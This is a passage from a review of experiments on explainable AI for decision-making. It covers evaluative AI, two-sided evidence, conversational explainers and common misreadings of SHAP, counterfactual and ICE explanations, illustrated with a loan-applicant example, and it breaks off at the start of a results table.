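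In the experiment, 302 people judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence about it. A second group saw the evidence about all three prices but no prediction. A third saw the evidence about the predicted price without learning which price that was. Le and colleagues scored the answers with a Brier score, the average squared gap between how likely people said their answer was to be right and whether it was right. Lower scores are better. The group with evidence about all three prices scored 0.27, and the other two scored 0.29 and 0.30. The differences were small but statistically significant. All three groups took about 18 minutes.

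The researchers chose the 12 houses so that the model was wrong about six of them. This matters because people who don't see a recommendation follow the model less often, whether it is right or wrong.

The same thing happened in a fact-checking experiment by Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. Eighty people, in five groups of 16, each judged 20 claims that their writers had designed to be hard to check. One group read ChatGPT's answer and its explanation. Another read two explanations side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false. The table shows how often people in both experiments gave the same answer as the model, whether or not they had seen that answer:

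| What people saw | Agreed when the model was right | Agreed when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| House prices: prediction with evidence | 82% | 74% |
| House prices: evidence about all three prices | 76% | 53% |
| Fact-checking: one explanation | 87% | 65% |
| Fact-checking: explanations for both sides | 73% | 44% |

Whether the two-sided version helps therefore depends on how often the model is right. In the fact-checking experiment, it raised people's accuracy by 21 percentage points when ChatGPT was wrong and lowered it by 14 points when ChatGPT was right. If those effects held for other models, two-sided explanations would improve accuracy overall only with a model that was right less than 60% of the time. ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims, so people who saw one side were more accurate overall, at roughly 75% compared with 69%. The same calculation for the house prices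 gives a break-even point of about 76% at most. The bank could repeat the calculation with its own figures, but it should also account for the money lost through each kind of error, since a bad loan may cost it more than turning down a good one.

Neither two-sided group clearly beat the simplest alternative. Si and colleagues gave another group ten Wikipedia passages without an explanation. This group was right 73% of the time, though it took 2.5 minutes per claim. The two-sided explanations were not significantly better than the passages, whether ChatGPT was right or wrong. Le and colleagues had no group that worked without AI, so their experiment cannot show whether the evidence was better than no help.

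*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) included such a group. In this experiment, 375 people in Germany used 20 facts, such as age and education, to estimate how likely each of four individuals was to earn more than the median income. The evidence came from SHAP and was shown as bar charts with a written version underneath. In the evaluative AI group, people had to press one button to see the evidence for a high income and another to see the evidence against it.

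| What people saw | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence behind buttons (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

Someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25. The evaluative AI group had the worst average score, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant, and each person made only four estimates, so the scores were bound to be noisy. All three groups that had evidence took longer than people working alone, and these differences were statistically significant. The model was right for 15 of the 20 individuals in the pool, which is close to the break-even point for the house prices, so a large gain was unlikely.

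A more recent experiment also found no gain in accuracy, but people made different kinds of mistakes. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people decide whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, some explored evidence without a recommendation, and three groups saw recommendations that were right 70% of the time.

To analyse the mistakes, Benk and Miller used signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two kinds of case apart from how much evidence they need before saying yes. If H is the share of true cases a person accepts, F is the share of false cases they accept, and Z converts a share into units of the normal distribution, then

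sensitivity d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

threshold c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

For example, suppose half of all applicants would repay. One loan officer approves 69% of those who would and 16% of those who would not. Another approves 84% and 31%. Both have a sensitivity of 1.5 and make the right decision about 77% of the time. But the first has a threshold of 0.25 and errs mostly by turning away good borrowers, while the second has a threshold of −0.25 and makes nearly twice as many bad loans.

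In the experiment, recommendations lowered people's thresholds by 0.19 to 0.34 compared with working alone. People who explored evidence without a recommendation had roughly the same threshold as those with no AI. However, they took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation. Knowing more about such puzzles improved people's sensitivity but did not stop recommendations from lowering their thresholds.

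Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias. However, people without recommendations had been very reluctant to say a theme was present, so the lower threshold may have brought judgments closer to neutral. Whether the shift does harm depends on which mistake is worse. A bank that wants its officers to apply a fixed standard of evidence has a reason to withhold recommendations, even if accuracy stays the same.

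### Do people learn the task?

A trainee loan officer should eventually be able to judge applications without the software. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people learn to make decisions on their own, using 628 participants who chose exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and the AI recommended pilates for her. The ordinary explanation listed everything that made pilates suitable. The contrastive explanation was that many people would choose resistance training, which may build muscle better, but that pilates does more for flexibility.

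The software used a separate model of how people answer to predict the likely human choice. People who saw these contrastive explanations improved their skill at the task significantly more than those who saw ordinary ones, and their decisions with the AI's help were no less accurate. When the software contrasted its advice with a randomly chosen exercise, people learned somewhat less, though the difference was only marginally significant. Asking people for their own choice first and contrasting the advice with it worked about as well for learning and accuracy, but left people feeling less competent and less in control.

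These explanations still recommend an answer, so people can learn even when they are given a recommendation. Miller would class them with Bluster because they give reasons to accept the machine's choice. An explanation for the trainee officer might read, "Many people would approve this applicant because of their income, but the short credit history and the debt ratio together count for more." Buçinca and colleagues measured only short-term learning, so the trainee might not remember the lesson a month later.

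Withholding the recommendation may also help people learn. Kornowicz cites an experiment by Gajos and Mamykina in which people who saw an explanation without a recommendation made better decisions and learned from it.

The software could also phrase its explanation as a question. It could ask the officer whether this applicant's short credit history makes them likely to default, rather than stating that the short history counts against approval. Buçinca and colleagues group such questions with evaluative AI as ways to make people think harder about AI advice. They note that many of these methods have shown promise for improving decisions, but often take more time or make the experience less pleasant.

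### Liking the reasons and understanding the model

Professionals can find an argument clear and still not want to use it. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025) showed eight doctors ten real cases of patients who had briefly lost consciousness. The doctors made their own diagnoses, then rated three kinds of argument for each case. One cited features that supported the diagnosis, one described what would have pointed to a different diagnosis, and one gave reasons to rule out the alternatives.

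The doctors found the supporting features the clearest and most plausible. They mostly said they would not use any of the three to explain a case to a colleague, although they often ruled out alternatives in their own explanations. In interviews, they said they had no information about how reliable the arguments were and disliked getting the same types for every case. The doctors had already made their diagnoses, so the study could not show whether the arguments would have changed any decisions.

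People without special training also value evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to rely on an AI system's verdicts about factual claims. They most often named the source documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong and whether or not they also saw an explanation. The documents were not sorted into evidence for and against each claim, so this result supports giving people access to evidence but not any particular way of arranging it.

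None of these experiments tested whether people could predict what the model would do with a new case. Miller lists understanding the machine as one benefit of evaluative AI, but that remains an assumption. The closest evidence comes from a second experiment by Le and colleagues, in which 95 people explained in writing why they chose a house price. Some of those who saw evidence about all three prices noticed that two had similar support, and recognised that the model was uncertain. People who saw only the predicted price and its evidence could not tell that the model was uncertain.

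### When two sides mislead

Giving both sides equal space can make a weak case look as good as a strong one. In a study by Si and colleagues, ChatGPT defended a false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in career wins. The opposing explanation correctly put him fifth, but both sounded equally sure and both cited Wikipedia, so some readers believed the wrong one. Readers could sometimes spot the weaker side. In about 27% of the reasons they gave for their judgments, they said that both explanations ended up supporting the same answer.

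The software could show how strong each reason is, as weight of evidence does. But those weights leave out how common each outcome is overall. Suppose the applicant's short credit history has a weight of −0.69 for repayment, their debt ratio −0.41 and their income +0.41. The total is −0.69, which halves the odds of repayment. If 90% of the bank's borrowers repay, the odds fall from 9 to 1 to 4.5 to 1, so the applicant still has an 82% chance of repaying (assuming the three features are independent among both repayers and defaulters). An officer who saw only the weights might think repayment unlikely, so the screen should also show the overall repayment rate.

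Correctly calculated evidence doesn't help people if the model is wrong about the case. For one house in the experiment by Le and colleagues, all the evidence favoured a medium price and strong evidence counted against a high one. Every participant chose medium, but the correct answer was high. Withholding the model's prediction didn't protect them from its error, because the evidence came from the same model.

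Two-sided evidence also usually takes longer to read. Vasileiou and colleagues, who favour argumentative systems, ask whether checking and correcting arguments might take longer than working alone. In Kornowicz's study, reading the evidence took longer and brought no measurable benefit. Miller expected evaluative AI to demand more effort but considers better decisions worth the extra effort. An extra 10 or 20 seconds would hardly matter for a large loan if it prevented mistakes. But some people will not make the effort. Only 63% of the evaluative AI group opened the evidence in every round, even though better estimates earned them more money.

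Finally, the reasons may be about the world rather than the model. Miller openly acknowledges this change of purpose. Ordinary explainable AI tries to explain the machine's diagnosis, whereas evaluative AI tries to explain the patient's symptoms. That is a good reply for an officer who makes the decision, because the officer needs to know whether a short credit history really makes default more likely, and the bank can check that against its repayment records.

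The reply fails when the model has made the decision and someone asks why. Liedeker and colleagues built their supporting arguments from the two features that mattered most to the model. If medical experts had not listed one of these features as relevant to the diagnosis, the researchers replaced it with a less influential one that the experts had listed. This probably made the arguments more plausible to doctors, but it also hid the cases in which the model relied on something odd. If the bank's software did the same, a refused applicant could receive a sensible list of reasons that left out the one that led to the refusal. A bank that uses both kinds of reasons should label the ones the model used.

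## Do conversations improve understanding of a model?

Researchers have tested whether conversations help people understand a model better than reports, dashboards or written answers do. Most trials favoured conversation, but one found no difference, and in some trials people could look up the answers during the test. The meaning of each result therefore depends on how the trial measured understanding.

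### Four measures of understanding

An experimenter can ask people how well they think they understand, check what they took from an explanation, have them predict the model's output (a simulation task), or see whether they can find the model's errors. For the refused loan applicant, the four measures might look like this:

| Measure | What the bank would ask | How the answer can mislead |
|---|---|---|
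| Rating | How well do you understand why we refused you, from 1 to 7? | The applicant may feel sure and be wrong |
| Comprehension question | Did your income raise or lower your score? | They may remember a sentence but be unable to apply it |
| Simulation task | A colleague has your income and debt ratio but a longer credit history. Would the model approve them? | They may guess from common sense |
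| Error finding | Is the model least reliable for debt ratios below 20%, from 20% to 60%, or above 60%? | They may know about lending but not about this model |

The simulation task comes closest to showing that someone can use an explanation, but people can score well without using it. For example, most people would guess that a longer credit history helps. Experimenters can account for this by testing people before and after they see an explanation. They also need to balance the outcomes in the test cases, because if the model approves 80% of them, a person who always answers "approve" will get 80% right.

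Ratings are the easiest measure to collect, but they can miss real differences. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), a computer assistant taught online workers two chess tactics, the fork and the pin. The workers solved up to ten practice puzzles with the assistant's advice and up to five test puzzles without it. After a practice mistake, one group saw only the recommended move. A second group also saw an empty explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous." A third saw a useful one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn."

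In a survey afterwards, the three groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were or how much they thought the assistant had explained. But people given useful explanations did better on the test puzzles than people given empty ones. The researchers scored each attempt as 1 / √(moves × seconds), and the averages were 0.129 for useful explanations and 0.102 for empty ones. Those scores correspond to solving a two-move puzzle in 30 and 48 seconds.

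The experiment is better evidence against relying on ratings than it is for useful explanations. The group with no explanations averaged 0.110 and did not do significantly worse than the group with useful ones. Shymanski and colleagues also left out 163 of the 371 attempts at test puzzles because people had not finished them, had taken too long or had made too many mistakes.

In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems*, Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) conclude from their own review of the field that ratings nevertheless dominate research on conversational explainers. Their search in early 2023 returned 1,339 records, and 15 studies met the review's criteria. Only one of the 15 evaluated its system with an objective task. In that study, people played a treasure-hunt game with a robot, and letting them ask the robot for its reasons did not significantly improve their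 performance.

*On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI* reviewed 48 studies of interactive explanations, including dialogue. Interaction made explanations seem more useful and improved the joint performance of people and AI, but it took longer. According to the review, researchers have rarely measured learning.

### Choosing questions instead of reading a report

Mindlin and colleagues ran one of the few trials based on a simulation task. They recruited 200 people online to learn how a model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They excluded participants who did not finish, rushed or failed attention checks, and analysed data from the remaining 107. Most of these rated their knowledge of machine learning as moderate or lower.

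Participants first judged ten people's incomes by intuition. They then completed ten learning rounds. In each round, they guessed the answer for one case, saw the model's prediction with explanations, and predicted the model's output for a slightly altered case. Finally, they predicted the model's output for the original ten people without explanations.

Both groups had the same explanations. The 54 people in one group read them in a report that listed everything at once. The 53 in the other group clicked on questions and got the answers one at a time in a chat window. They could ask which features mattered most, what would have to be different for the prediction to change, or what would happen if a single feature changed. They could not type their own questions, and the system did not use a language model.

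The two groups did about equally well on the first test, but the chat group did significantly better on the last one (p = 0.004). The paper doesn't give an effect size, but it does report a Mann-Whitney U of 998, from which one can be calculated. Pairing every chat user with every report reader makes 53 × 54 = 2,862 pairs, and U is the number of pairs in which the report reader scored higher, with ties counting as half. The chance that a randomly chosen chat user outscored a randomly chosen report reader was therefore

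1 − 998 / 2,862 = 0.65

If the format made no difference, the chance would be 0.50. The advantage is 0.30 as a rank-biserial correlation, on a scale from −1 to 1. This is a moderate effect, and it came from changing only how people reached the explanations.

The groups did not differ significantly in how well they thought they understood the model, so a survey alone would not have shown the benefit. They also did not differ in their predictions for the altered cases during the learning rounds. This is harder to explain, but the screen highlighted what had changed in those cases, which may have made them easy for both groups.

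The trial was also easier than many real situations. In a pilot with 80 computer science students, participants struggled with medical features and could not remember numerical thresholds, so Mindlin and colleagues switched to a dataset with mostly categorical features, such as occupation. The loan applicant's three features are all numbers, so the applicant might find it harder to remember what the model does with them.

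In the chat group, the strongest learners typically first asked which features mattered most and then what would happen if particular features changed. The weakest more often started with the what-if questions and stopped sooner. Both rated the what-if answers least useful, although the strongest learners had used them heavily. For the loan applicant, following the strongest learners' order would mean looking at the SHAP values first and then at the ICE curve for the debt ratio.

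The link between asking about particular features and understanding the model is much less certain than the main result. The published paper reports a correlation of 0.51, but an earlier version, based on the same trial, reports no significant correlation. The published version defines strong learners by their final score, while the earlier one defines them by how much they improved. Each compares only 15 strong learners with 15 weak ones. Even a reliable correlation would not show that the questions caused the learning, because attentive people may both ask more questions and remember more.

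### A human expert behind the chat window

Fixed questions can cover only the confusions that designers expected. In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, Zhang, Yang and Li (2023) let people ask anything. Sixty participants typed questions to what they believed was an automated system, but a human expert wrote the replies. Another 60 spent 15 minutes, the average length of a conversation, reading about the same explanations on their own. All 120 were students or staff at a university, and none had taken part in research on explainable AI.

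The explanations were pictures showing which parts of a photograph had influenced an image classifier. Half the participants saw explanations from LIME, which outlined the important areas, and half saw heatmaps from Grad-CAM. In the test, three neural networks gave the same labels to five photographs, and participants used the explanations to judge which network would be most accurate on new images. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. A good choice was a network that relied on several distinctive parts of an animal, such as a cat's head and body, and ignored the background.

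| Group | Right network, before | Right network, after | Self-rated understanding out of 7, before | Self-rated understanding out of 7, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, conversation | 38% | 53% | 4.03 | 5.30 |
| LIME, reading | 37% | 40% | 4.57 | 4.60 |
| Grad-CAM, conversation | 82% | 92% | 4.17 | 5.43 |
| Grad-CAM, reading | 81% | 79% | 4.07 | 4.40 |

With both methods, accuracy improved by 12 percentage points more after a conversation than after reading. People's ratings of their own understanding again did not match their test results. Before the conversations, people who saw heatmaps scored more than twice as high on the test as people who saw LIME's outlines, yet the two groups rated their understanding almost equally.

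The conversations also revealed misunderstandings that the experts had not expected. Several people thought that a heatmap showed the animal's actual body heat, and one asked whether the system needed a heat sensor. Others confused the explanation method with the classifier. Zhang and colleagues collected 397 questions, of which only 16 were about how to read the pictures. They take this as a sign that the pictures were fairly easy to understand, but people who thought that red meant warm had no reason to ask what it meant.

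The conversation group may have learned more because the experts could supply facts and examples that were not on the page, so the trial did not isolate the effect of the conversational format. Zhang and colleagues also chose photographs for which the better networks had the more sensible explanations, and explanations in practice are not always so helpful. Participants trusted the explanation methods more after the conversations, but the trial did not test whether this trust was justified.

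### A language model against written answers

Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, replaced the human expert with a language model and compared it with a stronger alternative. Their 42 participants, who had decision-making roles at work, predicted, with a model's help, how many bicycles a hire scheme would rent out in a given hour. The researchers had deliberately trained this model on too little data, and it made noticeable mistakes, such as predicting more rentals when the wind was strong.

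All participants saw the model's predictions and plots of how each feature contributed to them. During 16 practice cases with feedback, one group could also question an assistant that had access to the model. The other group could consult written questions and answers based on common questions from a pretest and the topics the assistant was meant to cover. After both kinds of help were removed, participants made predictions for new cases, then answered eight questions about how the model worked and eight about where it made mistakes.

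| Measure | Assistant | Written answers | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the model answered correctly | 50% | 47% | 20% by guessing |
| Questions about its errors answered correctly | 34% | 31% | 17% by guessing |
| Average error in predicted rentals | 101 | 98 | 121 for the model alone |

None of the differences between the two groups was statistically significant. Both groups predicted rentals better than the model did, but they may have done so without understanding it, since participants had practised with feedback and most people know that strong winds put cyclists off. No group saw the plots without help, so the trial also cannot show whether either kind of help was better than the plots alone.

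Kruschel and colleagues don't expect a much larger sample to change the result substantially, because the differences they observed were small. However, with about 21 people in each group, the trial cannot measure such differences precisely. Its results for the questions about the model are compatible with anything from an advantage of roughly 9 percentage points for the written answers to one of roughly 15 points for the assistant. If the assistant's true benefit were as large as the one Mindlin and colleagues found, a trial this small would fail to detect it more than half the time. Kruschel and colleagues present their results as preliminary and plan a fuller study.

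Citing an experiment by He and colleagues on loan decisions, they also warn that a language model's fluency could make people think they understand more than they do.

### Looking up an answer

The largest differences come from trials where people could use the conversational explainer while answering questions. In the original test of TalkToModel, Slack and colleagues asked 45 healthcare workers and 13 people with graduate-level training in machine learning ten questions about a diabetes model. Each person answered five with TalkToModel and five with a widely used explanation dashboard. A typical question was whether glucose mattered more than age for one patient's prediction.

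Healthcare workers answered 79% of the questions correctly with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard, counting "could not determine" as wrong. Machine-learning specialists got 94% right with TalkToModel and 46% with the dashboard. The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard.

Almost half of the healthcare workers' mistakes on the dashboard came from two questions about the most important features for one person. To answer these, they had to open the right tab, select the right person and rank the features. TalkToModel did all this in response to one typed question. The trial therefore shows that conversation can make information much easier to find, but not that anyone could have predicted the model's output after closing the program. The same limit applies to the user study in *SimXAI*.

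Although the specialists could find things quickly with TalkToModel, only 54% of them said they would be more likely to use it than the dashboard in future, compared with 73% of the healthcare workers. One specialist preferred to examine the data personally rather than get an answer within seconds.

Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026) controlled the content more tightly in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*. Their chatbot and dashboard used the same heart disease model and the same three explanation methods: SHAP, counterfactuals and what-if analysis. They recruited ten people with healthcare backgrounds but excluded five because their answers showed signs of improper AI assistance or other misconduct. Any unsupervised test of understanding has this problem, since participants can pass the questions to another chatbot.

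With either interface, all five remaining participants could find a patient's prediction and the effect of changing one feature. Their answers differed between the interfaces when they were asked which feature had contributed most to one patient's prediction. With the chatbot, four of the five named the feature that SHAP ranked first for that patient. With the dashboard, which showed rankings for the patient and for the whole model side by side, all five named the top feature for the whole model. In the loan case, the same mistake would be telling the applicant that income mattered most because it matters most for applicants in general, when their own score depended most on their short credit history.

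The chatbot also led one participant to confuse two models. When asked to describe the model that made the predictions, which was a small decision tree, the participant named Gemini, the language model that ran the conversation. Someone who makes this mistake may judge the predictions by what they have heard about Gemini.

Participants generally found the chatbot easier and clearer, but they did not trust it more or expect to use it more. All three interviewed participants wanted a single tool combining a chat with a dashboard. Five participants are too few to show which interface is better, but the results can suggest what to test next.

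### Why the results differ

| Trial | People analysed | Conversation | Compared with | Explainer available during the test? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mindlin and colleagues | 107 | Fixed questions, prepared answers | A report with the same content | No | Better simulation |
| Zhang and colleagues | 120 | Free questions to a hidden human expert | 15 minutes of reading | No | Better choice of network |
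| Kruschel and colleagues | 42 | Free questions to a language model | Written questions and answers | No | No significant difference |
| Slack and colleagues | 58 | Free questions to TalkToModel | A dashboard | Yes | More correct answers in about half the time |
| Barbu and colleagues | 5 | Free questions to a language model | A dashboard with the same methods | Yes | Mixed |

The most likely reason the studies disagree is that they compared conversation with different formats. Conversation did better than a report that showed everything at once, a page people had to reread, and a dashboard that was hard to navigate, but not measurably better than written answers to common questions.

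Like the chat that Mindlin and colleagues tested, those written answers were prepared in advance for a fixed set of questions. The results of the two trials may therefore be consistent. Taking explanations one question at a time may help, and a free conversation with a language model may add little to that. The comparison is loose, though, because the chat's answers were about individual cases, while the written answers gave general guidance on reading the plots.

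Fixed questions helped in one trial. Letting people phrase their own questions helped in another but made no measurable difference in a third, so the type of question does not by itself explain the mixed results. Free questions have a clearer advantage when people hold beliefs that a designer would not anticipate, such as the idea that a classifier measures body heat.

Engagement probably mattered too. Conversations in Zhang and colleagues' trial averaged 27 turns. Participants in Mindlin and colleagues' trial had to make a guess before every explanation, and the analysis excluded inattentive participants. In Kruschel and colleagues' trial, asking for help was optional and participants made only modest use of it, which could have hidden the benefit of a good assistant. But applicants refused by a bank can also ignore a chatbot, so a trial in which everyone has to use one may overstate how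 much it would help them.

Kruschel and colleagues suggest that their model may have been too transparent for an assistant to add much, because the plots already showed how each feature contributed to a prediction. The other two trials that removed the explainer before the test used models that are much harder to interpret. But participants got about half of the questions about the transparent model wrong, so they still had a lot to learn. Kruschel and colleagues plan to test their explanation by adding an opaque model to their full study.

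Two of the three trials that took the explainer away before the test still found a benefit. Xuan and colleagues also made their chatbot unavailable during their assessment. A test that leaves the explainer open measures what people can find out rather than what they have learned. What they can find out may matter more for a loan officer who always has the software at hand.

The applicant may spend months paying off debt before applying again, so they need to remember what they learned. The trials that tested people without the explainer all did so in the same session. The planned study by Kruschel and colleagues will separate the effects of the plots, the feedback and the type of help, and will include a group with no help. A bank would also need to test people again weeks later, for instance by asking whether a debt ratio of 40% would be low enough.

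## Misreading an explanation, and correcting the misreading

An applicant who remembers an explanation perfectly may still have misread it. Suppose they see −0.10 beside the debt ratio on a SHAP chart and conclude that they should lower the ratio. Their conclusion is correct, but the chart doesn't support it, because a SHAP share doesn't show what the model would predict at a ratio of 40% or 50%. A second bank's model might give the same −0.10 to someone with a debt ratio of 2%, because it marks down people who have hardly ever borrowed. If that person reasoned the same way and paid off the little they owed, their score could fall further. Both charts would be faithful to their models, so faithfulness doesn't prevent this mistake.

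### What each method leaves open

Changing one feature can also change the SHAP share of another. Lowering the applicant's debt ratio to 35% would raise their score by 0.11. Suppose that learning a ratio of 35% before anything else lowers the expected score only from 0.60 to 0.59. Averaging over the orders in which the features can be learned then gives the debt ratio a share of −0.02 instead of −0.10, and the credit history a share of −0.17 instead of −0.20. SHAP therefore attributes 0.03 of the 0.11 gain to credit history, even though the applicant's credit history has not changed.

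Both shares move in the same direction here, but they don't have to. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) plotted the SHAP values for age in a group of similar heart patients. The values rose with age, which suggests that the model would give an older patient a higher risk. But when the researchers varied one patient's age and held everything else fixed, the predicted risk fell as age increased. Changing the age can also change the shares of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, and the plot for age doesn't show those changes. Such a plot reliably shows how the prediction changes with a feature only if the model is additive, meaning that it sums a separate effect for each feature.

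The problem is general. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for moderately rich types of model, including neural networks, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at some common tasks, such as working out what a person could change to get a better result. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) gives examples in which SHAP and LIME fail at this task, and shows that the underlying difficulty arises even with quadratic functions. The sign of a SHAP value may still often point the right way, but a reader can't tell from the chart whether it does. Bilodeau and colleagues note that running the model repeatedly on changed inputs, which is how an ICE curve is made, can work better.

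Counterfactuals lead to different mistakes. When the bank tells the applicant that they would have been approved with a debt ratio of 35%, they may conclude that the debt ratio was the main reason for the refusal, even though the short credit history lowered the score twice as much.

People may also expect a counterfactual explanation's advice to hold in circumstances it doesn't cover. Günther and colleagues imagine a 32-year-old whose bank advises her to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She plans to earn more and save $5,000 a year. By the time she has the money, she will be 34 with a higher income, but the counterfactual was for a 32-year-old with her original income. With some models, a balance above $14,000 could even lead to another refusal.

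The applicant's ICE curve shows only how the prediction changes with the debt ratio, so its steepness does not mean that the debt ratio mattered more than the other features. It would also be a mistake to expect a friend's curve to look the same. This model penalises heavy debts less when the credit history is long, so a friend with a long history would probably have a flatter curve.

People can also mistake a fact about a model for a fact about the world. In two experiments, Tešić and Hahn (2022), *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked 364 people to advise Tom, a fictional friend who wanted a higher salary. Some learned that an AI system had predicted a salary below £30,000 for him. Others also read counterfactuals, for example that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had rented a penthouse. Those who read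 the counterfactuals recommended steps like renting a penthouse more strongly, although they did not consider these features significantly better predictors of salary. The effect was fairly small. In the second experiment, adding a short note that AI systems learn correlations, not causes, brought recommendations back to about the same strength as among people who had seen only the prediction.

### Clear charts and trained readers

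People may be especially likely to read too much into an explanation they find easy. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, 200 lay people judged two statements about each of four explanations, one that could be checked against the explanation and one outside its scope, for which the right answer was "cannot infer". They recognised the out-of-scope statement most often with a counterfactual, but even then only 39% were right, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three answers. They did worse with feature importance charts and maps of the model's decisions, the two types whose content they understood best. Those who misread the feature importance chart were also more confident than those who recognised its limits.

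Technical training doesn't reliably prevent misreading either. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicted income. Some used SHAP, and the rest used a simpler type of model that comes with its own charts. The researchers had built six common problems into the task. For example, they had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions spike at that age. Only four participants noticed something was wrong. Another could not account for the spike but decided it made sense because the explanation clearly showed it. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

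Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, who all had access to a tutorial. Only 5.6% could accurately describe what the scores in a chart of a single prediction represented, and 54.6% did not understand them at all. Some participants saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. They had less confidence in the model, but did not rate it significantly less ready for use. Participants with more experience of machine learning were more cautious about using the model.

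Many of these data scientists misunderstood what the chart showed. Other readers understand what it shows but then draw wrong conclusions from it. These mistakes are harder to notice because the readers' first answers are correct.

### Leaky explanations

Xuan and colleagues studied this second kind of mistake in interviews with nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning. They looked at a SHAP chart, a counterfactual and a set of ICE curves for Alex, a fictional customer whose request for a higher credit limit had scored 31 when he needed 50. They saw one explanation at a time and used it to answer the four questions that the first section put to the invented applicant's explanations. When an explanation contained the answer, they generally found it. When it did not, they rarely said so, and instead made an assumption about how the explanation worked:

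| Explanation | Unsupported assumption | Interviewees | The loan applicant's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | A feature's share shows which way to change it | 4 of 9 | My debt ratio has a negative share, so I should lower it |
| Counterfactual | The features to change mattered most | 7 of 9 | My debt ratio was the main reason for the refusal |
| ICE curve | A steeper curve means a more important feature | 9 of 9 | The curve is steep, so my debt ratio mattered most |
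| ICE curve | Other people's predictions follow the same trend | 9 of 9 | My friend would gain as much from paying off debt |

Xuan and colleagues call such explanations leaky, after the "leaky abstractions" of software development. A programmer can use a simplified tool without knowing how it works until some hidden detail matters. Likewise, the applicant can read the largest bar off a SHAP chart without knowing about orders of discovery. But if they want to know what to change, they need to know how SHAP works just to see that the chart doesn't contain the answer. A chart can therefore be leaky for one question and adequate for another.

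The interview may have encouraged guessing, since people asked to answer a question from a chart naturally assume that the chart contains an answer. The later online trial addresses this by offering "cannot tell from this explanation" as an option.

Next, the interviewees saw all three explanations together on a dashboard, which contained the answers to all four questions. Many stuck with the explanation they found most intuitive and used the others to confirm what they already believed. One had ranked the features by their ICE curves, found that the SHAP chart seemed to agree, and took this as proof that ICE curves show importance. Another could not understand the SHAP chart and ignored it.

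Finally, they questioned a chatbot that, like most conversational explainers, chose a suitable explanation for each question. It made the information easier to find, but people often kept their misreadings. One person read about feature attribution and still believed that the features in a counterfactual must be the important ones. The chatbot had given the right explanation but had not said what was wrong with the earlier inference.

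An applicant who misunderstands ICE curves is likely to make the same mistake the next time they see one without a chatbot, even if they eventually learn that their credit history weighed most.

### The Explanation Navigator

Xuan and colleagues designed the Explanation Navigator to correct the misreading as well as answer the question. For each explanation method, its developers write down what the method is for, how it works and what nobody can conclude from it. A language model, GPT-5.1, consults these notes during the conversation. Suppose the applicant is looking at their ICE curve and asks, "Was my debt ratio the main reason?" The software then takes four steps:

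1. **Identify the need.** The applicant wants to know which feature weighed most in their score.
2. **Check it against the scope.** According to the notes, an ICE curve cannot rank features. If it could answer the question, the software would simply use it to reply.
3. **Explain why the inference fails.** The software replies that the curve varies only the debt ratio and keeps credit history and income fixed, so it can't show which of the three mattered most.
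4. **Supply a suitable explanation.** The software runs SHAP, shows that the short credit history lowered the score most, and explains why this chart can answer the question. The ICE curve stays on the screen for comparison.

An ordinary conversational explainer would go straight from the first step to the SHAP chart. The software mentions only the limit relevant to the question, because a full list would leave the applicant to work out which limits mattered.

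The third and fourth steps follow research on refutation texts, which name a common misconception, explain why it is wrong and give the correct account. *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (2025), a meta-analysis of controlled experiments, found that these texts consistently worked better than texts without a refutation. *Refutation texts and argumentation for conceptual change* (Asterhan and Resnick, 2019) describes the evidence as less clear for complex, deeply held misconceptions. A belief that someone formed about a chart five minutes ago should be easier to change, but the Navigator has to infer the misconception from a question, whereas the writer of a refutation text knows it in advance.

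### The online trial

Xuan and colleagues tested the design on 316 people, about half of whom saw SHAP charts while the rest saw ICE curves. Within each half, one group had only the explanation and a brief note on what it showed. A second group could also use a chatbot that stopped after the third step, scope disclosure. A third group had the full Navigator. The two chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two sample applicants.

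The researchers then removed the chatbots and asked everyone ten questions about two new applicants. The explanation had enough information to answer four of them, and the correct answer to the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation."

| Correct answers | Explanation only | Scope disclosure | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
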